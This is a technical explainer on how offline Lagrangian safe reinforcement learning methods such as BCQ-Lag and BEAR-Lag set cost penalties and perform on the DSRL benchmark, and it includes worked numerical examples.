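# How offline Lagrangian methods perform on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

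## Learning under a cost limit from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program receives a score after it acts, and training shifts it towards actions that lead to higher scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score for harm, which must stay under a limit. In the offline version, the program learns only from a fixed set of recordings, which suits settings such as driving or industrial control, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

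Offline Lagrangian methods approach this problem by multiplying the harm score by a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracting the result from the main score. During training, they raise the weight when estimated harm is above the limit and lower it when harm is below. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) combined offline learning with multiplier updates. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) then added a multiplier to BCQ and BEAR, two offline methods that keep learned behaviour close to the recordings, and used the resulting methods, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, as baselines for its own algorithm. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested both baselines on 38 simulated tasks, where they were sometimes too risky and sometimes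 too cautious.

### A car, a circle and a limit

One of those 38 tasks is CarCircle, from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a simulator built for this kind of problem. A four-wheeled car has to drive clockwise around a circle. At each time step, the controller reads eight numbers, called the *state*, and sets a target wheel speed and steering angle, which together form the *action*. The *reward* for that step grows with the car's speed and its closeness to the circle. The car incurs a separate *cost* when it leaves a safety zone between two boundaries. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, at most 300 steps here, and a *trajectory* is its full record.

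A *policy*, written π, gives a probability to each action in each state. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) consists of the states, the actions, the dynamics that lead from one state to the next, the distribution of starting states, the reward and the cost. An ordinary Markov decision process has the same parts except the cost.

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is then

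maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the *cost limit*. For CarCircle, Liu and colleagues set κ at 10, 20 and 40 in turn. If each step outside the zone costs one unit, a limit of 20 allows the car to spend an average of 20 of its 300 steps outside.

Maximising reward conflicts with keeping cost low on this task. Gronauer first trained the car with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and the resulting policy incurred 5.49 times his cost limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, an earlier set of simulated robot tasks, also keeps cost separate from reward, and robots trained there without constraints often ran into clutter while maximising reward.

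Papers differ on whether the definition discounts costs. Liu and colleagues add up the costs of an episode, while Xu and colleagues first multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 300 is multiplied by about 0.05. A discounted estimate and an undiscounted limit are therefore on different scales, and an implementation has to convert one before comparing them.

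### The limit binds an average

C(π) is an expectation, so κ limits the average cost over episodes and not the cost of any single episode. For example, suppose κ is 20 and the car finishes half its episodes with a cost of 0 and the other half with a cost of 40. Its average cost is 20, so it meets the limit even though half its episodes exceed 20.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven ways to state a safety constraint, and this expected total is among the most popular. A stricter one, which the half-and-half car would fail, requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. A requirement on every time step is stricter still. Xu and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and they call the constraint on the average, which they study, a soft constraint.

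An experiment by Le and colleagues illustrates the soft reading of a cost limit, in which the limit applies to the average over runs. Their agent crosses an 8×8 grid of ice with holes in it and incurs a cost of 1 if it steps into a hole. They set the limit at 0.1 and interpret it as an acceptable probability of failure, so roughly one run in ten may end in a hole. In the literature on BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, "safe" has this averaged meaning.

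### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a single quantity,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. At λ = 0, cost doesn't count, and the best policy is the one an unconstrained learner would find. At λ = 2, a unit of cost has to bring in at least two units of reward to be worth incurring. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so training searches for it. Training raises λ if the policy's cost is above κ, so the next policy gives up some reward to reduce cost, and lowers λ if the cost is below κ.

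For example, suppose the cost limit κ is 20 and the car can drive in only two ways: fast, with reward 100 and cost 60, or carefully, with reward 70 and cost 15. At λ = 0, fast driving scores higher, 100 to 70, but its cost is 40 over the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 1, fast driving scores 100 − 40 = 60 and careful driving scores 70 + 5 = 75, so the learner switches to careful driving. Its cost is 5 under the limit, so λ falls, and once λ drops below ⅔, fast driving scores higher again.

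With only these two policies, neither the multiplier nor the driving ever settles. The car does best by driving fast in one episode out of nine, at random, which gives an average cost of exactly 20 and an average reward of about 73. The algorithm of Le and colleagues returns this kind of mixture by keeping all the policies met during training and drawing one at random for each run. A method that keeps a single policy cannot do this, which matters for the duality gap, the possible shortfall between the penalised problem and the original one. Richer tasks offer many intermediate ways of driving, but a multiplier can still overshoot, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observed in ordinary online training (*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, 2020).

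The method is appealing largely because it works with standard algorithms. Total reward and total cost are both sums over time steps, so, as Wachi and colleagues point out, their weighted combination has the same form as an ordinary reward. For a fixed λ, a learner can treat r − λc as the reward and run any standard algorithm. This also works with recorded data. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) replace each reward in the dataset with a penalised one, then run an offline algorithm that does not account for cost.

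For a fixed λ, the term λκ adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not affect which policy scores highest. The limit κ influences behaviour only through the update of λ, which compares the policy's cost with κ. If that comparison is wrong, nothing else in the method enforces the limit.

Le and colleagues tested something close to picking a good weight λ by hand instead of updating it. On a simulated racing car with two constraints, one on braking and one on distance from the centre of the lane, they ran a competing offline method with λ fixed at the values their own algorithm had found. The competing method did well on the main objective but broke the constraints, and the outcome was sensitive to small changes in λ. It also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adjusting the weight.

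Lagrangian methods work rather well when the learner can interact with the environment during training. In Gronauer's experiments, TRPO-L, which is TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, brought the CarCircle cost down to 0.89 of the limit and kept 76% of the unconstrained return. It beat the other three constrained algorithms on 10 of the 16 tasks. Gronauer tuned each algorithm separately for each task and kept the best setting, which makes all of them look better. Still, CarCircle evidently has policies that are both fast and within a cost limit, and online training with a multiplier can find one.

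### What changes when the learner cannot drive

In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset. Each entry records a state, action, reward, cost and next state, but not which policy produced it. Liu and colleagues' dataset for CarCircle has 1,450 trajectories with episode costs of up to 100, so it includes many trajectories that exceed all three limits.

An online learner can check the cost limit by running the current policy for twenty episodes and comparing the average cost with κ. Offline, the learner can't run the policy, so it has to estimate a new policy's cost from recordings of other policies, a problem known as off-policy evaluation. Le and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where one can check a constraint by passing the training data through the classifier. That check doesn't work for a new driving policy, because it would reach positions that the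 old ones never reached.

The usual tool is a *cost critic*, a neural network Q_c(s, a) that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s. A second critic does the same for reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this pair as the normal equipment of safe reinforcement learning. Training moves the cost critic's prediction for each recorded step towards a target,

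c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′),

where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the recorded next state, and a′ is the action that the *current policy* would take in s′. Every item in the target comes from the data except a′.

The action a′ can introduce errors into the target. Suppose that near the boundary of the zone the recordings contain only cars that slow down, but seeking reward pushes the new policy towards full speed there. Full speed is then an *out-of-distribution action*, meaning one that the dataset does not contain, or hardly contains, in that state. The network still predicts a value for it by extrapolating from the data it has seen. The error in that prediction enters the target for the previous step and spreads back, step by step, towards the start of the episode.

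Xu and colleagues note that a policy trained to maximise predicted value drifts towards out-of-distribution actions whose value the critic has overestimated. An online learner would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. Similarly, a policy penalised for predicted cost should drift towards actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Even online learners have this problem when they reuse old experience. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), most methods of that type use a multiplier and underestimate cost, so they often violate their constraints.

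How much this matters depends on what the dataset covers. On the ice grid, Le and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories from a shortest-path policy with random moves mixed in. Such data leaves few gaps on an 8×8 grid with four possible moves, and their learned policy always met the cost limit. Xu and colleagues later adapted the same algorithm to three simulated robots with continuous joint torques, where no dataset can cover every action. It diverged on all three, which they attributed to value errors from out-of-distribution actions. Their adaptation may also have contributed, but the difference between the two results is consistent with their explanation.

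The standard precaution is to keep the new policy near the recorded behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes the offline problem with this as a second constraint,

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε,

where π_β is the policy behind the data, D measures how far two policies differ and ε is a small allowance. Xu and colleagues object that the two constraints can clash. If the recorded cars often left the zone, a policy that stays close to them will often leave it too. One could delete the unsafe recordings first, but much of the high-reward driving goes with them.

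### Violation and over-conservatism

A policy commits a *violation* when C(π) > κ. It is *over-conservative* when it meets the limit but earns far less reward than another policy that also meets it. In the extreme case, a car that stays parked inside the safety zone meets every limit but accomplishes nothing.

A single measurement of average cost can reveal a violation, but detecting over-conservatism requires a comparison with another policy, because a low reward might be the best that the limit allows. In Gronauer's results on CarCircle, CPO, another constrained algorithm, earned 34% of the unconstrained return at 0.97 of the cost limit. TRPO-L earned 76% at a lower cost, so CPO's policy was over-conservative. This shows that a policy can be over-conservative even when its cost is close to the limit.

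Liu and colleagues trace both failures, exceeding the cost limit and being too cautious, to errors in the cost critic. Suppose the limit κ is 20 and a policy's true cost is 35, but the critic predicts 15. The multiplier λ falls, which weakens the penalty, and nothing in the dataset reveals the mistake. If the true cost is instead 12 and the critic predicts 30, λ rises and the policy slows the car even though it was already within the limit. If the prediction stays above 20 however the car drives, λ keeps rising until reward has little effect on the policy. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes both failures to biased cost estimates, which can make the multiplier too low or too high. The direction of the bias can differ between tasks, so the same code with the same settings can exceed the limit on one task and be too cautious on another.

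Errors matter less in reward estimates than in cost estimates. Adding 10 to every reward prediction doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the policy stays the same, but adding 10 to every cost prediction can move a policy's estimated cost from below the limit κ to above it. Liu and colleagues similarly note that small biases rarely hurt ordinary offline learning, but that a safety threshold changes this. This sensitivity also limits what deliberate pessimism can achieve. A designer can inflate the cost estimates to guard against violations, but wherever the original estimates were already accurate or too high, inflating them lowers reward to provide more safety than the limit requires.

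## How BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag set the policy and the penalty

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag both train a reward critic and a cost critic on recorded steps, and both score an action by its predicted reward minus λ times its predicted cost. They differ in how they keep the policy close to the recorded data. BCQ-Lag builds each action from an imitation of the recorded ones, while BEAR-Lag lets a network choose any action and penalises it for straying from the data.

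### Two ways to stay near the data

BCQ, short for batch-constrained Q-learning, begins by learning to imitate the dataset. It uses a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a recorded action and its state into a random code z, and the decoder turns z and the state back into an action. Training adjusts both networks to

maximise E[log p(a | s, z)] − β · KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, 1)),

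where p is the decoder and q the encoder. The log-probability measures how well the decoder reproduces the recorded action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The constant β sets its weight.

After this training, BCQ can draw z from the normal distribution and decode it into an action typical of the dataset in that state. If half the recorded cars slow down near the edge of the safety zone and half speed up, roughly half the decoded actions there will slow the car down and the rest will speed it up.

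Imitation alone cannot improve on the recordings, so BCQ adds a *perturbation network* ξ that shifts each decoded action â slightly:

a = â + ξ(s, â), with every component of ξ between −Φ and Φ.

Φ defaults to 0.05 in d3rlpy, a library for offline reinforcement learning. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and the decoder proposes 0.30, the final command lies between 0.25 and 0.35. BCQ draws several such candidates (100 by default in d3rlpy) and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Because every candidate starts from an imitated action, the critics rarely have to evaluate actions far from the data.

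BEAR has an ordinary policy network, which could in principle output any action. It limits the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. This quantity compares two sets of samples through a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the policy, and y and y′ are independent draws from the data. MMD² is zero when the two distributions match. Exact states almost never repeat in a continuous task, so the dataset seldom holds several actions for the same state. BEAR therefore draws y and y′ from a generative model of the kind BCQ uses.

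For example, let −1 stand for careful driving and 1 for fast driving, and suppose the recordings in some state contain equal numbers of each. With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²), a policy that mixes them equally has an MMD² of 0. The MMD² is 0.49 for a policy that always drives carefully and 0.77 for one that always drives at a middle speed of 0, which is not in the recordings. So BEAR penalises a policy for dropping one of two recorded behaviours, but less than for always choosing the unrecorded speed halfway between them.

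### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of recorded transitions, 512 in Liu and colleagues' settings. The cost critic's target is the one given earlier, c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′), and the reward critic's is r + γ · Q_r(s′, a′). The algorithm adjusts each critic to reduce the squared gap between its prediction for (s, a) and its target. Suppose the car earned a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on the recorded step, and for (s′, a′) the reward critic predicts 60 and the cost critic predicts 5. With γ = 0.99, the targets are 1 + 59.4 = 60.4 for reward and 1 + 4.95 = 5.95 for cost.

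Implementations often train two reward critics and use the lower prediction in the target to counter overestimated rewards. Doing the same for cost would be harmful, because the lower cost prediction is the less cautious one. Xu and colleagues make this point about their own algorithm, CPQ, which takes the minimum only for reward.

With the critics updated, the algorithm improves the policy, or *actor*. BCQ-Lag's actor objective is

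maximise E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − κ_Q)],

where s comes from the dataset, a comes from the policy and κ_Q is the cost limit expressed on the critic's scale. BEAR-Lag subtracts one more term, μ(MMD² − ε), where ε is the discrepancy it allows and μ is a second multiplier for that constraint.

In BCQ-Lag, λ acts on the perturbation network. Suppose that shifting the decoded steering command from 0.30 to 0.35 again gives Q_r = 62 and Q_c = 9, while shifting it to 0.25 gives 58 and 4. At λ = 0.5, the penalised scores are 57.5 and 56, so the network learns to steer towards 0.35. At λ = 1, they are 53 and 54, so it learns to steer towards 0.25. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.8. If staying in the zone required a command of −0.2, no value of λ could move this candidate there, and the policy would need a different sample from the decoder.

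The step ends with the multipliers. In the 2021 versions, Xu and colleagues adjust them by dual gradient descent, which for the cost constraint means

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(Ĉ − κ_Q)).

Ĉ is the average of Q_c over the batch, with actions from the current policy, and ρ is a small learning rate. BEAR-Lag's μ follows the same rule, with MMD² − ε in place of the cost violation.

BEAR-Lag runs two multipliers together, which can weaken the influence of reward on the policy. BCQ-Lag avoids this problem. If the three parts of BEAR-Lag's objective have similar influence per unit of weight, reward accounts for 1/(1 + λ + μ) of the total. That is a third when both multipliers are 1, but less than 5% when both are 10. Xu and colleagues report this kind of dilution in BEAR-Lag, where the two multipliers rose alternately, each in response to its own constraint, and the reward critic lost influence.

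### The PID multiplier

OSRL, the algorithm library that Liu and colleagues released with their datasets, keeps BCQ and BEAR as the base methods but sets λ with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Engineers use these controllers widely, for instance to hold a temperature at a set value.

Stooke and colleagues brought the idea to Lagrange multipliers. They observed that the ordinary update is integral control, since it adds up past violations. A sum responds late. It is still small when a violation begins, and it remains large for a while after the violation has ended. Their controller adds a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising:

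Δ = Ĉ − κ
I ← max(0, I + Δ)
D = max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_prev)
λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Here Ĉ_prev is the cost estimate from the previous update, and Ĉ and κ must be on the same scale. D is zero when the cost falls, so it counteracts increases without slowing decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

For BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, Liu and colleagues list the gains K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.003 and K_D = 0.001. The table shows four updates calculated with these gains, a cost limit of 20 and invented cost estimates. I and Ĉ_prev start at zero, so the first estimate of 60 is treated as a rise of 60.

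| Update | Ĉ | Δ | I | D | λ with PID | λ from the integral term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 4.000 + 0.120 + 0.060 = 4.180 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 3.000 + 0.210 = 3.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 0.500 + 0.225 = 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 15 | −5 | 70 | 0 | −0.500 + 0.210 < 0, so 0 | 0.210 |

The proportional term supplies nearly all of the penalty here. It makes λ large at once and removes the penalty as soon as the estimate drops below the limit. The derivative term has little effect at this gain, since even a sudden rise of 10 in the estimate adds only 0.01 to λ.

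A PID multiplier can still grow very large when the estimated cost stays above the limit for a long time, because the integral term eventually makes up most of λ. If the estimate stays 1 above the limit for 10,000 updates, I reaches 10,000 and λ reaches 30.1, of which the proportional term contributes 0.1. If the estimate then moved to 1 below the limit, λ would fall by 0.003 per update and need about 10,000 more updates to reach zero. Training in OSRL lasts 100,000 gradient steps or more, which is long enough for this build-up if λ changes at every step.

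A large λ also makes the policy updates large, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues counter this by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 30.1 this limits the size of the update, but reward still receives only about 3% of the weight.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a λ 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1, a navigation task in Safety Gym, by scaling rewards up and down by a factor of 10. With fixed gains, training went very differently at each scale. When they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, the runs became nearly identical. OSRL uses one set of gains for many tasks, so those gains may suit some tasks much better than others.

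The controller's input also differs. Stooke and colleagues worked online and fed it the undiscounted costs of episodes the current policy had just run. An offline method has to feed it an estimate of the policy's cost. A PID rule can damp the swings caused by a slow multiplier, but it can't correct a wrong estimate.

### Turning an episode limit into a critic limit

In DSRL, the dataset collection that accompanies OSRL, users set the cost limit κ as an undiscounted episode total. An implementation therefore has to convert κ into a limit κ_Q on the critic's discounted scale. Xu and colleagues needed no conversion in 2021 because they applied their limit of 30 to the discounted total torque on a robot's joints.

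A simple conversion spreads the permitted cost evenly over the T steps of an episode and then discounts it:

κ_Q = (κ / T) · (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

With κ = 20 and γ = 0.99, κ_Q is 6.34 for a 300-step CarCircle episode and 2.00 for a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode.

The conversion is exact only if the policy's expected cost is the same at every step and the comparison uses the critic's value at the start of an episode. Neither condition holds in general. Xu and colleagues define C(π) for episodes that begin in a starting state, but their actor objective averages Q_c over all states in the dataset.

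Both departures can change the verdict on a policy. The next table compares three cars, each of which pays a cost of 1 per step outside the zone. It assumes a critic that makes no errors at all and stops counting at step 300, and the last column averages over the states that each car itself visits. Against a converted limit of 6.34, the results are:

| When the cost occurs | True episode cost | Critic's value at the start | Average over all 300 steps |
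|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 20 steps in expectation | 20 | 6.34 | 4.57 |
| In the first 60 steps | 60 | 45.28 | 5.06 |
| In the last 80 steps | 80 | 6.05 | 24.67 |

The car that spends its last 80 steps outside the zone has four times the permitted cost. Its discounted cost from the start of the episode is still within the limit, because discounting shrinks costs that lie far ahead. Averaging the discounted future cost over all steps puts this car over the limit, but the car that spends its first 60 steps outside still passes, since most of the states in its average come after those steps. When the car with evenly spread costs is exactly at the limit, its average is 28% below it, because states near the end have little future cost left. An evenly spread cost of 27.7 per episode would therefore meet a limit of 20.

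The last of these errors depends on how the critic treats the end of an episode. DSRL flags episodes that end in a failure, such as a fall, separately from those that run out of time. If an implementation lets the targets continue past the time limit, the evenly spread cost gives a value of 6.67 in every state. The car at the cost limit then appears to be 5% over it instead of 28% under.

Averaging over the dataset adds a further distortion because the recorded states come from other policies. Suppose a careful policy has a predicted cost of 2 from states inside the zone and 15 from states outside it, because it needs time to drive back. If 40% of the recorded states lie outside, the average is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 15 = 7.2. This is above 6.34, so λ rises, even though a car that starts inside the zone would stay well within the limit. These distortions would remain even with unlimited data and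 a perfect critic, unlike the critic errors that Liu and colleagues blame for both failures.

The conversion also changes how strongly λ responds to a violation. A policy with a cost of 40 spread evenly over an episode exceeds a limit of 20 by 20. On the critic's scale, the excess measured from the start of the episode is 6.34 in a 300-step task and 2.00 in a 1,000-step task. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term would be 2.0 on the episode scale but 0.63 and 0.20 on the critic's scale. The same violation therefore produces a weaker penalty in longer episodes unless the designer raises the gains.

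### When staying close conflicts with staying safe

Xu and colleagues called the combination of a cost critic, a closeness constraint and multipliers naïve, mainly because a policy that stays close to data containing both safe and unsafe behaviour may exceed the cost limit.

Whether the two constraints conflict depends on the data, the cost limit and ε. In the earlier car example, fast driving has a cost of 60, slow driving has a cost of 15, and the limit is 20. If the recordings contain both equally often, exact imitation has an average cost of 37.5. To meet the limit, the policy may drive fast at most one time in nine. With −1 and 1 as the two actions and the same kernel as before, a policy that drives fast one time in nine has an MMD² of 0.30 from the data. The policy can therefore meet both constraints if ε is at least 0.30, but not if it is smaller.

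When no policy satisfies both constraints, at least one violation persists regardless of the values of the multipliers λ and μ. As both multipliers rise, they push the policy in opposite directions, and neither push helps it earn reward.

The argument gets stronger as safe actions become rarer. If 95% of the recorded actions are fast, meeting the limit requires an MMD² of about 1.38, so ε would have to be more than four times as large. An ε that large gives much less of the protection against out-of-distribution actions that the constraint was meant to provide.

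The conflict disappears if the limit is 40, because exact imitation of the evenly mixed data already stays within it. The conflict also depends on where the unsafe actions occur, because the closeness constraint compares actions within a state. If careful cars keep to an inner line and fast cars to an outer one, the recordings along the inner line contain only careful driving. A policy that starts on the inner line can copy those recordings closely and stay within the limit, no matter how many fast cars are in the rest of the dataset.

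The argument applies less directly to BCQ-Lag than to BEAR-Lag, since BCQ doesn't explicitly limit the distance between two distributions. BCQ-Lag's behaviour depends on how it selects among the decoder's samples. Even if only 5% of the decoded actions are careful, a set of 100 candidates includes at least one careful action 99.4% of the time. An implementation that ranks the candidates by Q_r − λQ_c could pick a careful one and drive safely while staying near recorded behaviour. An implementation that draws a single candidate would drive fast 95% of the time, because shifting the action by at most 0.05 can't turn fast driving into careful driving.

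Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the unsafe recordings and combining parts of them with parts of the safe ones. For example, a car could take the fast line through a stretch where it incurs no cost and the careful line elsewhere. Offline RL researchers call this *stitching*.

Their experiments used data likely to produce the conflict. For each of three simulated robots, half the transitions came from a policy trained to respect the limit of 30 and half from a high-reward policy that exceeded it. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag performed worse than CPQ, which has no explicit closeness constraint, and BEAR-Lag performed worse than BCQ-Lag. That ordering agrees with the argument, but CPQ also trains its critics differently, and all three datasets had the same mix, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from the conflict.

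## How the DSRL benchmark tests a method

Liu and colleagues built a much broader test than Xu and colleagues' test on three robots, and released it as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. Along with DSRL and OSRL, it includes FSRL, a package that trains online agents to generate the recordings.

### Three simulators

The 38 tasks come from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Content | Trajectories | Cost limits |
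|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 16 navigation tasks, 5 running or swimming tasks with a speed limit | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Four robots, each with a running task and a circling task | 15,384 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Three levels of road difficulty, each with three traffic densities | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The Bullet figure is the sum of Liu and colleagues' per-task counts. Their overview gives 14,498, which is lower by 886, exactly the number of trajectories in the BallCircle task. The total is over 75,000 with either figure.

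CarCircle, the running example so far, belongs to Bullet-Safety-Gym. In PointGoal1, from Safety-Gymnasium, a small robot called Point must reach a goal without entering any of eight hazards. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation defines the reward for a step as (D_last − D_now)β, where D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant, plus a bonus each time the robot reaches the goal. The hazards generate cost, but the single vase in the arena does not. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

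The simulator places the robot and the objects at random at the start of each PointGoal1 episode. Sometimes this leaves a clear path to the goal, so even a reckless policy earns a high reward with zero cost. Liu and colleagues call such starts "lucky". In this task, a single low-cost trajectory is therefore weak evidence that the policy is careful. It is better evidence in the Bullet tasks, which are largely deterministic.

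In the MetaDrive tasks, a car drives among other vehicles. At each step, the policy takes 261 numbers as input and sets two controls. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a reward with three parts: progress along the lane, current speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and a one-time reward when the episode ends. DSRL installs its own copy of the simulator, so its reward weights may differ. Cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so driving faster can increase both reward and cost.

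The same cost limit can be strict in one task and loose in another because episodes differ in length. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 20 allows a robot in PointGoal1 to spend 2% of an episode's 1,000 steps in hazards. BallRun episodes last only 100 steps, so even the tightest Bullet limit of 10 allows 10% of the steps to be unsafe.

### Recordings made by online safe learners

Liu and colleagues generated the data by training seven online algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training and varied the algorithm and its settings, which produced both cautious and risky behaviour. They also kept a minimum amount of randomness in the agents' actions so the agents could still adapt when the cost limit changed.

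Four of the seven algorithms are standard learners with a PID multiplier. Two of these, based on DDPG and SAC, reuse stored experience much as an offline method does, but they update λ using fresh costs from the current policy. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the same kind of controller without access to fresh costs. The task can be easy for an online learner. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues say that most of their algorithms solve a car-circling task in about ten minutes on four processors.

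After merging the recordings, DSRL applies a *density filter*. If each trajectory is plotted by its total cost and total reward, the filter deletes trajectories from the crowded regions of the graph. For example, if 900 trajectories have costs near 10 and rewards near 300, while 20 have costs near 60 and rewards near 450, the filter removes many of the 900 and keeps most or all of the 20.

The resulting dataset covers a wide range of outcomes, but it no longer reflects how often the original agents produced each one. The expected cost of BC-All, the baseline that imitates the whole dataset, therefore depends on what the filter kept. The filter also affects methods that stay close to the data, because the data is a mixture of behaviour that no single agent produced.

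A dataset can cover a wide range of episode totals and still leave out many actions. One car might leave the safety zone once for 20 steps, and another might leave it 20 times for one step each. If their total rewards also match, the filter treats the two trajectories as near-duplicates, although they contain different states and actions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded trajectories may not be redundant. A cost critic learns from individual steps, so it can still be evaluated on out-of-distribution actions even when the dataset's trajectories fill the cost-reward graph.

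Real recordings are often even narrower. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues) criticised earlier offline benchmarks for using rich and overly exploratory data, and *Neorl-2* (Gao, Tu and Qin, 2025) describes real-world datasets as often conservative and limited. A factory whose controllers rarely break a limit has few recordings of what happens when they do. A cost critic would probably be harder to train on such data than on DSRL's, but imitation would be safer because the recorded behaviour already meets the limit.

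The range of recorded costs also varies between tasks in the benchmark. In CarRun, the highest trajectory cost is 40, which equals the task's loosest limit, so every recorded trajectory is safe to copy at that limit. In CarCircle2, a Safety-Gymnasium task, recorded costs reach 400, five times the task's loosest limit of 80.

### How the benchmark scores reward and cost

Rewards have different units in different tasks, so Liu and colleagues rescale them:

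normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

R is the policy's measured episode reward, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. If r_min is 100 and r_max is 500, a policy that earns 400 scores 0.75. The benchmark keeps the reference values fixed when a user filters the dataset, so scores on different versions of the data remain comparable. A policy scores below 0 if its reward is lower than r_min, and above 1 if its reward is higher than r_max.

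The return at the top of this scale may come from a trajectory that exceeds the cost limit. If the trajectory that earned 500 had a cost of 100, for example, a policy that stays within a limit of 10 might be unable to earn more than 300. The best possible score at that limit would then be 0.5. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a method is too conservative.

For cost, the formula is

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε),

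where C is the measured episode cost. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when κ is 0 and equals zero otherwise. All the limits in the benchmark are positive, so the score is simply C/κ. A cost of 30 under a limit of 20 gives 1.5, a violation of 50%.

Earlier studies usually tested a single limit. Liu and colleagues use three per task, as the table of suites shows, and train three policies for each limit, each with a different random seed. They run the final policy from each training run for 20 episodes. A method's score on one task therefore averages 180 episodes from nine policies, and testing BCQ-Lag on all 38 tasks takes 342 training runs.

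The DSRL benchmark applies the same test to BEAR-Lag, CPQ and four other methods: BC-All, BC-Safe, COptiDICE and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the cost limit. COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to estimate how often a new policy would visit each state and action. CDT generates actions with a sequence model that takes the desired cost as an input, so it is the only method tested that doesn't need retraining for each limit.

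### What the average over three limits hides

Liu and colleagues mark a method as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1. Suppose a method ignores the limit and always produces a policy with a cost of 17. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425, which average 0.99. The method counts as safe, even though its cost exceeds the tightest limit by 70%.

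More generally, a fixed cost C has an average score of

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 = 7C/120,

which is below 1 for any C up to about 17.1. With Safety-Gymnasium's limits, the corresponding cost is about 34.3, well above the tightest limit of 20.

The label can also rank methods oddly, as these invented results show.

| Costs at limits 10, 20 and 40 | Normalised costs | Average | Limits exceeded | Label |
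|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 1.70, 0.85, 0.43 | 0.99 | 1 | Safe |
| 5, 21, 42 | 0.50, 1.05, 1.05 | 0.87 | 2 | Safe |
| 25, 10, 10 | 2.50, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.08 | 1 | Unsafe |
| 10.5, 21, 42 | 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05 | 3 | Unsafe |

DSRL divides cost by the limit, so one unit of cost counts four times as much at a limit of 10 as at a limit of 40, and results at the tightest limit tend to dominate the average. Averaging over seeds can also hide failures. For example, three policies with normalised costs of 0, 0 and 2.7 average 0.9, which is below the normalised limit of 1 even though the third policy exceeds it.

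An "unsafe" label, given for an average above 1, means that at least one of the nine policies exceeded its cost limit in the test episodes, since the average could not be above 1 if all nine had stayed within their limits. A "safe" label is less informative because the average can be below 1 even if some policies exceeded their limits. The method therefore broke some limit on at least as many tasks as have averages above 1.

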